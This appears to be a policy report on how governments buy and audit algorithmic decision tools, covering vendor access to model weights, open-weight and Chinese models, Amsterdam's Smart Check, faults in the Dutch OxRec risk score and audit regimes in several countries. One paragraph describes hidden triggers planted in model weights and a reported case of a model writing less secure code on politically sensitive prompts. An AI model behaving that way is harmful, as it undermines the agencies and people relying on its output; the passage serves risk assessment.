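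The main obstacle is that vendors won't hand over the model weights, and the US government has not required them to. According to Crowell & Moring, the June version of GSA's clause expressly said that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Under the Canadian clause, a vendor might also argue that it never "released" a hosted model to the department, because it sold access to a service. Accepting that argument would make the clause easy to satisfy but nearly useless for the tools that change most often.

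So for most hosted models, a department can't obtain literal delivery, and a contract that simply repeats the clause invites everyone to ignore it. It would be better to require what the vendor can deliver:

- the software around the model, the vendor's standing instructions and the document store, in every version
- a hash of the weights for each version
- a promise to keep each version running, or able to run again, until the last appeal against a result from it has ended
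- reruns of disputed cases on the original version, with the agency's auditor watching

The first of these alone would have explained the wrong deadline in the housing letter. The third is the hardest to get. If claimants have six weeks to object and a court case can last two years, the vendor has to keep each version for more than two years after its last decision. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but preserving the weights does not by itself let a customer use them. If a vendor refuses, the agency may have only the outputs in its own records.

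### What open weights add and leave out

An agency can meet the Canadian delivery requirement for the model itself by downloading one with open weights. It can keep the file for as long as it likes, and nobody can update or retire that copy without its consent. An agency that runs the model on its own machines can also prevent the changes in batch size and software that make a hosted model's output vary, so a rerun will usually reproduce the original text. It doesn't have to send claimants' files outside the agency.

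When an agency uses an open-weight model, auditors have white-box access without having to ask the vendor. A claimant's expert can download the same weights, which avoids a dispute about trade secrets. The agency can also fine-tune the model itself.

But open weights come without much of what the FactSheet covers. Most developers withhold the training data. There may also be no one to contact when the model fails, and no one committed to fixing security holes in the software that runs it. If the agency becomes the provider under the AI Act, it has no vendor to share the duties with.

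Running a model in-house requires staff as well as hardware. Suppose an agency buys a €250,000 server that lasts five years and hires two engineers at €90,000 a year each. That comes to €230,000 a year before electricity, or €1.15 per decision if the agency makes 200,000 decisions a year. A hosted model might write the same decision letters for a few cents each. If ten agencies of that size shared the server and the engineers, the cost would fall to about 12 cents per decision, provided the server could handle the work.

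An agency can instead pay a hosting company to run an open model. It still needs a contract with most of the terms above, but it has a much stronger bargaining position. If the host raises its price or wants to drop the version, the agency can take the same model file to a competitor and rerun its reference cases there to check that nothing has changed.

Procurement rules can exclude open models by accident. GSA's June draft required contractors to pass duties on to everyone in the supply chain, including the model's developer. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, called this unworkable for developers of open-weights models in its August comments (PSC, 2026). A developer that lets anyone download its model may have no contract with the company selling a product built on it. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the possible exclusion of open-source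 AI (Will, 2026). These companies have products to sell, and another trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, complained more generally that the draft departed from common commercial practice (CGP, 2026). But the objection about open models also serves agencies, because the draft was meant to give them control and would have made it harder to buy the models they can control most.

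### The choice of model, and the objections to Chinese ones

In December 2026, an agency that wants open weights can choose among models such as Amazon's Ergo (released at the start of the month), Large 4 from the French company Mistral, and several Chinese families, including Moonshot's Kimi. The best open models are Chinese and trail the strongest hosted models by some months, though this gap may matter little for tasks such as drafting a refusal letter.

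The Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives recommended in November that the government bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. GSA had already proposed prohibiting foreign AI altogether in a March draft. Under the June version, contractors were to maximise their use of American companies' models, and incidental foreign components were allowed.

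The risk of data ending up in China, a common objection, is a good reason not to send claimants' files to a service hosted there, but it doesn't apply to a downloaded model running on a server with no outside connection.

Hidden behaviour is a more difficult problem. A developer could train a model to act normally until it meets a particular phrase, and no known method of inspecting the weights can rule this out. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an unintended result of the model's training, but the insecure code would be a problem for an agency either way. American or French weights could contain a trigger too, but the Chinese government has both the power to demand one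 from Chinese companies and a motive to use it against foreign agencies.

Political slant is easier to test for. An asylum officer who asks a model for a summary of conditions in Xinjiang could get a misleading one. Testing the model on a few dozen questions with known answers would probably show whether it has this slant.

How much these risks matter depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it drafts letters on an isolated server and a caseworker reads each one, a hidden trigger has few ways to cause serious harm. Letting the same model change entries in the payroll register or write the agency's software would be unwise. An agency that chooses a Chinese model should keep a tested alternative ready, if only because a legislature may order it to switch.

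### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Some agencies build their own tools, but ownership doesn't guarantee openness. Spain owned BOSCO and still kept its code secret. Amsterdam was more open about Smart Check, a model meant to select which applications for income support needed investigation before the city approved them. The city shared documents and several versions of the model with MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

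City staff chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can read. Like Harald's score, it adds up a contribution from each factor, but that contribution can follow a curve instead of depending on a single weight. For example, a second registered address might add little to the risk and a fifth might add a lot. Smart Check used 15 factors, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The team left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid factors that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.

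The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. These covered only people the city had chosen to investigate, so the data contained little about everyone else, and any bias in those choices could carry over into the model.

In the team's tests, the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The team could not have found this by reading the curves, because none of the 15 factors recorded nationality or background. They found it by counting the errors in each group, which was possible only because they had that information separately.

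Amsterdam tried to repair the model by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. As a simplified example, suppose investigators had found errors in 60 of 100 files from one group and 40 of 100 from another. If each file with an error counts as two thirds of a file in the first group and as one and a half files in the second, errors make up half the weighted total in both (40 of 80 and 60 of 120). The model is then less likely to associate the first group's characteristics with errors. The correction worked on the test data, where Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were now about equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

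In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. The bias returned in a different form, and Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The pilot therefore failed to deliver the fewer, better-chosen investigations the city had hoped for. Amsterdam abandoned the project that November, after spending an estimated €500,000 on its own work and €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

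The team had balanced the model on past investigations, and the people who applied during the pilot may have differed from the people in those cases. A weight that corrects a bias in one population can overcorrect in another, which could explain the reversal. The pilot was also short, so the exact size of the new gaps is less certain than the finding that the model was no improvement.

Smart Check did not work, even though its model was readable and its public-spirited designers chose the factors carefully and tested repeatedly for bias. Transparency therefore does not guarantee that a tool will be accurate or fair. But because the city had the model, the data and the outcomes, it could find a fault, try to fix it and learn that the fix had failed before the tool became part of routine decisions. A buyer with good records could have measured the same gaps in a commercial product, but would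 have needed the vendor to reweight the data, and might have had to pay for the rest of the contract after it stopped using the product.

An advisory council that included benefit recipients had opposed Smart Check before the pilot. Its members questioned whether errors and fraud were a large enough problem to justify scoring every applicant, a question that bias testing could not resolve. After the city abandoned the model, caseworkers still had to choose whom to investigate. To know whether applicants were better off, the city would also have to count caseworkers' wrongful suspicions by nationality and gender.

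## Public audit regimes and what they have found

Amsterdam chose to test Smart Check and found that it did not work. A public audit regime should expose such faults even when an agency would rather not look for them. Whether it does depends on who inspects the tool, what they can demand to see, and what happens after a bad result.

| Regime | Who checks, and with what access | When | What the public sees | After a bad result |
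|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Court of Audit | State auditors with access to government records | During use | A full report | Recommendations to ministers |
| Dutch justice inspectorate | Inspectors who read code and interview staff | During use | A full report | Recommendations to the organisation |
| Canada's impact assessments | The department, plus an expert it chooses | Before use | The answers and a summary of the review | Stricter safeguards at higher scores |
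| UK transparency records | The department | Around launch | The record | Nothing specified |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The agency | Before and during use | An inventory and summaries of waivers | The agency must stop using the tool or waive the rule |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An auditor whom the employer hires | Before use, then yearly | A summary of the results | No duty to stop |
| US health-software rule | The developer; certifiers check the software | Before certification, with later updates | Nothing; the information goes to users | Possible loss of certification |
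| EU AI Act | The vendor and agency, then national authorities | Before and during use | A register entry | An authority can order a correction or withdrawal |

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands has examined government algorithms more closely than most countries, after scandals in which algorithms contributed to discrimination against parents who claimed childcare benefits and against students. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2021), the independent state auditor, could analyse every algorithm in its first review because none was a black box. But the government had no common list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the court wrote one in consultation with government bodies, covering governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics.

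The Netherlands Court of Audit (2022) then applied the list to nine algorithms in current use. It chose algorithms that affected the public and carried risk, and that covered a range of policy fields and types of technology. Three met all the basic requirements. One decides whether people are medically fit to drive, another matches traffic fines to number plates, and the third checks benefit payments. Because the court deliberately looked for risky algorithms, its results can't be used to estimate how many government algorithms would pass.

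Many of the failures were mundane. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Two had outsourced development and management without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of these, the National Office for Identity Data, could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely. Vendor secrecy did not stop the auditors from establishing all this, because they could ask for evidence that the organisations should already have had.

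The Netherlands Court of Audit can recommend changes but not impose them. The responsible state secretary promised action at once, but the court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because they seemed at odds with that promise. It also warned that switching an algorithm off has drawbacks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one for personal budget applications, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

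### What the Dutch register contains

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, of which 5 per cent were in the government's public Algorithm Register. This figure somewhat overstates the gap in registration, since 167 of the systems were experiments and the organisations had already ended 141. More seriously, for 35 per cent of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the system performed as expected, in some cases because they had not set a goal for it.

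The organisations had also not weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half of their systems. They classified most of them as minimal risk, and the court pointed out that they had an incentive to do so. All these figures come from the organisations' own answers, so they depend on what the organisations chose to call AI and how risky they judged it to be.

The Dutch algorithm register opened in early 2022 and held 1,000 algorithms by September 2025, according to the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). The Dutch government (2025) told the senate that central government bodies had agreed to register all their high-risk AI by the end of 2025. In mid-2025 the government reported that the tax administration had identified 84 algorithms with a significant impact, dealt with 39 and published 35.

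Registration was based on policy and agreements, although the interior ministry had looked into making it a legal duty. The Dutch government was also examining whether general administrative law should require more transparency about algorithmic decisions. The register covers high-risk AI and other high-impact algorithms. Government guidelines described in *Netherlands* (2026) count even simple rule-based models as algorithms, so Dutch policy can cover rule-based programs that the AI Act would probably exclude.

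### The probation service's faulty risk score

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people. Since 2018 they have used OxRec, a risk score developed at Oxford University, and its use was compulsory. OxRec uses 13 facts, such as age, sex and drug misuse, to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend within one or two years, and labels it low, medium or high. Officers used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined OxRec in 2025 and published the results in February 2026 in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-Risk Use of Algorithms").

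The inspectors compared the probation service's source code with the formula that OxRec's developers had published in a scientific journal. They found three faults, all present since the launch in 2018:

- The software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so it set prisoners' risk too low and other people's too high.
- It treated anyone who had been in prison for less than six months as a non-prisoner.
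- For general reoffending, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571.

For short-term prisoners, the first two faults cancelled out. The software wrongly sent them to the non-prisoners' formula, but the two formulas had been swapped, so it used the correct one. Fixing only the swap would therefore have made their scores wrong, though rerunning old cases would have revealed the mistake.

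The wrong weight did less harm. OxRec is a Cox regression, in which the weights multiply the rate at which people reoffend. The software set that rate about 6 per cent too low for drug users (e^(0.512 − 0.571) = 0.94). In an ordinary model of this type, that lowers a risk of 36 per cent to about 34 per cent.

Other problems came from deliberate decisions. Oxford's researchers had calculated the weights from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch service also used the tool for suspects who had not been convicted. In a test on 15,401 Dutch people, the chance that the tool ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. It also greatly overestimated Dutch reoffending, so the developers scaled down everyone's predicted risk but kept the Swedish weights.

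The Dutch version also left out two of the original factors. It omitted severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because the Dutch test data did not include it. The software therefore treated everyone as free of such illness and underestimated the risk for those who had it. The service also dropped migration background, to avoid discrimination. Everyone instead received 30.75 per cent of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of Swedish prisoners who had one. The inspectors note that properly removing a factor requires recalculating all the weights without it.

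To estimate the combined effect, they ran about 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through both the intended version and the one in use.

| Risk label in the version in use | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

People have often misread these figures. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), for example, reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". But the simulation counted every combination of answers once, however rare among real suspects, so the share of real people with a wrong label could be higher or lower than 21 per cent. The simulation also measured error against the intended formula, which itself often fails to predict what a person will do.

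### Why nobody noticed for seven years

When the software underestimated the risk of general reoffending, it did so by an average of 4.9 percentage points. An officer who saw 34 per cent instead of 39 would have no reason to suspect an error. The screen showed the percentage and the label but not how much each fact had contributed, so officers could not see that the weight given to drugs was wrong or that the formula was meant for another group. Officers also often never learn whether the people they advise on reoffend.

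The training discouraged officers from trusting their own doubts. A podcast for staff compared an officer's judgement to tossing a coin. It also suggested that an officer who rated someone a medium risk when OxRec's result was low could check whether the score was within a point or two of medium, and adjust her judgement accordingly. The software showed OxRec's result just before the officer entered her final assessment, and automatically copied the result into her report. If she disagreed with it, she had to give reasons.

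Officers' final assessments matched OxRec's in 78 per cent of cases. The officers might have reached the same conclusions without it, but the inspectors interviewed five of them and heard that the score counted as much as the officers' own estimates and sometimes settled doubtful cases.

It would be unreasonable to expect a probation officer to discover a swapped formula in OxRec. The probation service had too few software tests, did not regularly check the tool's predictions and had nobody with overall responsibility for it. The formula was published, so someone with a calculator and a test account could probably have found the swap in an afternoon by working out one prisoner's risk by hand. No vendor was hiding anything, and the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid even praised the service for its transparency, because every report to the court disclosed the use of OxRec and its prediction.

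The inspectors also examined three simpler tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. These add up whole points for each answer, and officers can see the points. Their formulas contained no software faults, but the program did not calculate the combined score that the manuals require when officers use more than one tool. The labels were also confusing, because "High" starts at a 19.6 per cent risk on one of these tools but at 50 per cent for general reoffending on OxRec, and officers see no percentage for the sexual-offence tools.

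### From the warning to the pause

The inspectorate warned the probation service's board in July 2025. The service repaired the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have consulted it about 25,000 times in those seven months, including some after the repair. In written answers to parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), the government said an earlier pause would not have been responsible because staff first needed new working arrangements. During the pause, officers rely on their structured assessment and have colleagues check it.

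A service should have a plan for pausing a tool before it needs one. If the service had already agreed how officers would work without the score, it might have stopped using the tool within days. The inspectorate had said it would be logical to suspend the tool if repairs took long, but it could not force a suspension and noted the service's fears about disruption.

The government also says it cannot find out whether the faults changed any advice. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary argued that advice always rests on human judgement, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards. That is true of the judgement, but it may still be possible to reconstruct the scores. The inspectors wrote that the service could have retrained OxRec on the data it had collected since 2018,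 so at least some of the answers must still exist. The service could run them through the correct formula and list the people whose label would change, and their lawyers could then check how the court used the label. The inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mention an OxRec estimate, but most rulings never appear online.

According to DutchNews.nl, the probation service's director told the television programme Nieuwsuur that she could not rule out early releases or longer sentences caused by the faults, but thought them very unlikely. There is little evidence either way without the recalculation.

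Much earlier, in 2020, the law professor Gijs van Dijck had warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The service replied that the score changed predictions by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. This was a poor defence, because under the Dutch human rights institute's rules a likely stand-in for ethnicity is acceptable only if, among other things, it makes the predictions substantially better, and a factor with hardly any effect can't do that. The service had never tested OxRec without the neighbourhood score or income. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid has promised to investigate both and to check the software fully before anyone uses OxRec again.

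### Canada's questionnaire and expert review

Canada tries to catch problems before a system launches. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which also contains the access clauses for proprietary software, requires federal departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire of roughly a hundred questions about the decision, the data, the people affected and the planned safeguards. The answers produce a risk score as a percentage of the maximum, and each quarter of the scale corresponds to a level from I to IV. At levels III and IV, a person has to make the final decision.

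The scoring rewards safeguards, which can oddly remove the requirement that a person make the final decision. A department whose own answers earn at least 80 per cent of the points for safeguards gets 15 per cent off its risk score. A system with a risk score of 54 per cent then drops to about 46 per cent, which moves it from level III to level II, where the requirement no longer applies.

From level II upwards, the department must have a qualified expert of its own choosing review the system, and must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. An expert who ran a few test cases would probably have found OxRec's swapped formulas, but one who read only the documentation would have missed them, because it described the right formula.

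Federal departments had published only 18 assessments by April 2024, when the Canadian Press reported on a database of about 300 automated tools in the federal government, compiled by the researcher Joanna Redden. Many of those tools may not have needed an assessment, since the directive covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions. But an outsider could not tell which were exempt and which had overdue assessments.

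In the summer of 2022, the Canadian border agency's ArriveCAN app sent about 10,000 vaccinated travellers mistaken instructions to quarantine. The federal privacy commissioner investigated after a complaint and concluded that the agency had not done enough to ensure that its information about the travellers was accurate.

### Transparency records and auditors in the UK

In February 2024 the British government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard compulsory for central departments. They must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with people directly. By January 2025 there were 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported in 2024 that 32 of the 87 public bodies it surveyed were already using AI, so many tools probably had no record.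 Each department writes its own records, and no outside auditor checks them against the tools.

The Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advances of universal credit, the main working-age benefit. In 2023 the NAO reported, from its regular audit of the department's accounts, that the department had limited ability to test the model for unfair effects.

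The department's own analysis in February 2024 found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" linked to age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this only in December, when the Guardian reported on documents that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained under freedom-of-information law. The department replied that a person always makes the final decision, but a wrongly selected claimant may still wait longer for the money.

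### High-impact AI in the US government

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 covers federal agencies' use of AI. It was issued in April 2025 together with M-25-22, which sets purchasing rules. M-25-21 treats AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and give affected people a way to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to document their compliance, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet these requirements.

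This is a stronger sanction than any in the Dutch cases, but the agency applies it to itself. Its own officials decide whether a system is high-impact and whether it complies, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The agency reports waivers to the budget office and publishes a summary. If no waiver appears for a tool, the tool may comply, the agency may not consider it high-impact, or nobody may have checked.

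The yearly inventories can show such gaps. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security listed Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that immigration officers use on their phones, as high-impact and already deployed. The entry for Immigration and Customs Enforcement listed the impact assessment as incomplete, although the memorandum requires it before deployment. The inventory exposed this breach of procedure but could not show how often the app misidentifies people.

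### Information for clinicians

Since January 2025, a US federal rule has required certified health-record software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool the developer supplies with it. These include the tool's purpose, the patients it suits, its training data, how the developer checked it for fairness, and how well it performed in outside tests. The rule covers this software in both public and private hospitals.

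A sepsis warning model from Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, shows why clinicians might want this information. Wong and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital and reported in 2021 that it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic's own figures had looked considerably better. The researchers could test the model without its weights because the hospital knew which patients had developed sepsis. Under the rule, a clinician elsewhere could at least see whether anyone had run such a test.

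But certifiers mainly check that the software can display the information, and a clinician seeing a patient is unlikely to read 31 entries. In December 2025 the health department proposed withdrawing the requirement as part of a wider effort to cut developers' costs. Shortening the list would be better. A hospital's buyers and safety staff have time to read it even if doctors don't, and without the rule they would have to negotiate for the same facts in each contract.

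### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with poor results.

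Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. A missing report could therefore mean a breach or an exemption, so Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance". Galdón-Clavell, who cites the study, describes the 391 as covered employers, but nobody outside the companies could know that.

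Galdón-Clavell also reports that 96 per cent of the published audits showed passing ratios. This is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, since an employer with bad results can stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

The city's consumer protection department enforces the law mostly in response to complaints, and it received only two in the first two years. Rejected candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of this enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Since both groups applied the same law to the same companies, much of the difference must have come from how thoroughly each group looked.

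### Public duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives public agencies that use high-risk systems several duties of their own. Article 27 requires most agencies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The agency has to describe how and how often it will use the system, who could suffer harm and in what way, how staff will oversee the system, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. It sends the results to the national supervisory authority.

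The agency must also register its use in an EU database, with a summary of that assessment, and may not use a system the vendor has not registered. Under Article 86, a person harmed by a decision can ask the agency for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They can also complain to the supervisory authority, which can order a correction or withdrawal.

A rights assessment would probably have raised OxRec's neighbourhood score as an issue. It would not have revealed the swapped formulas, because nobody has to run the software to complete it. An explanation under Article 86 could also have missed the error, since an officer could have said in good faith that prison status affected a man's score without knowing that it had done so in the wrong direction.

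These duties have been postponed. Galdón-Clavell gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems, which include those used for benefits, hiring and policing. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reports that the amendment with both dates took effect in July 2026. The exemption for existing systems runs until August 2030, so an agency that starts using a tool just before the first deadline could probably avoid most of the duties for more than two years.

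The probation service and the inspectorate disagree about whether the Act covers OxRec. The service argued that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning during use. The inspectorate answered that the Act does not require this, and that a computer had learned OxRec's weights from data. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) agree that the Act does not require continued learning, but are less certain that the computer learned the weights. In a Cox regression like OxRec's, people choose the facts and the structure, and the computer only estimates the weights, which many researchers would call ordinary statistics. But a common type of spam filter divides the work between people and computer in the same way, and computer scientists call it machine learning.

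The inspectorate excluded the three sexual-offence tools, reasoning that people had devised their rules. But according to its appendix, the developers chose the factors by studying which ones correlated with reoffending, then assigned them points. If tools built this way fall outside the Act, a vendor might avoid its duties by rounding a risk score's weights to whole numbers. A draft Dutch law would make the data protection authority the supervisor for high-risk uses, so it would probably have to settle such questions.

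### The powers that exposed faults

In each of these cases, somebody independent obtained evidence beyond the organisation's own public description of its tool. The inspectors who found OxRec's faults could compare its source code with the published formula. New York's state comptroller could examine the same companies as the city and reach a different count. The Michigan researchers had patients' diagnoses, and the Public Law Project could demand an analysis that a department had not published.

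Questionnaires and registers have mostly produced such descriptions. Even an honest and complete register entry for OxRec would have given readers the wrong impression, although its formula would have been correct. Registers are still useful because inspectors need a list to choose from, and the American inventory revealed a missing assessment without any inspection. But a regime that only compiles a list leaves the agency to find its own mistakes.

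The Dutch inspectorate spent ten months inspecting four tools. At that pace, one such team would need more than 200 years to inspect the 1,000 algorithms in the register. A quicker check could cover many more tools. Each agency could add 20 invented cases to its register entry, with the correct results worked out independently from the rules or the formula, and rerun them after every update. Rerunning them takes minutes for rule programs and risk scores, and this check would very probably have caught the swapped formulas in 2018.

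The regimes also tend to separate the power to find a fault from the power to stop the tool. Dutch inspectors found the faults but could only recommend a pause. An American agency must stop using a tool that doesn't comply, but it judges compliance itself. Authorities under the AI Act will have both powers, provided the tool counts as AI and they have staff who can read the code.
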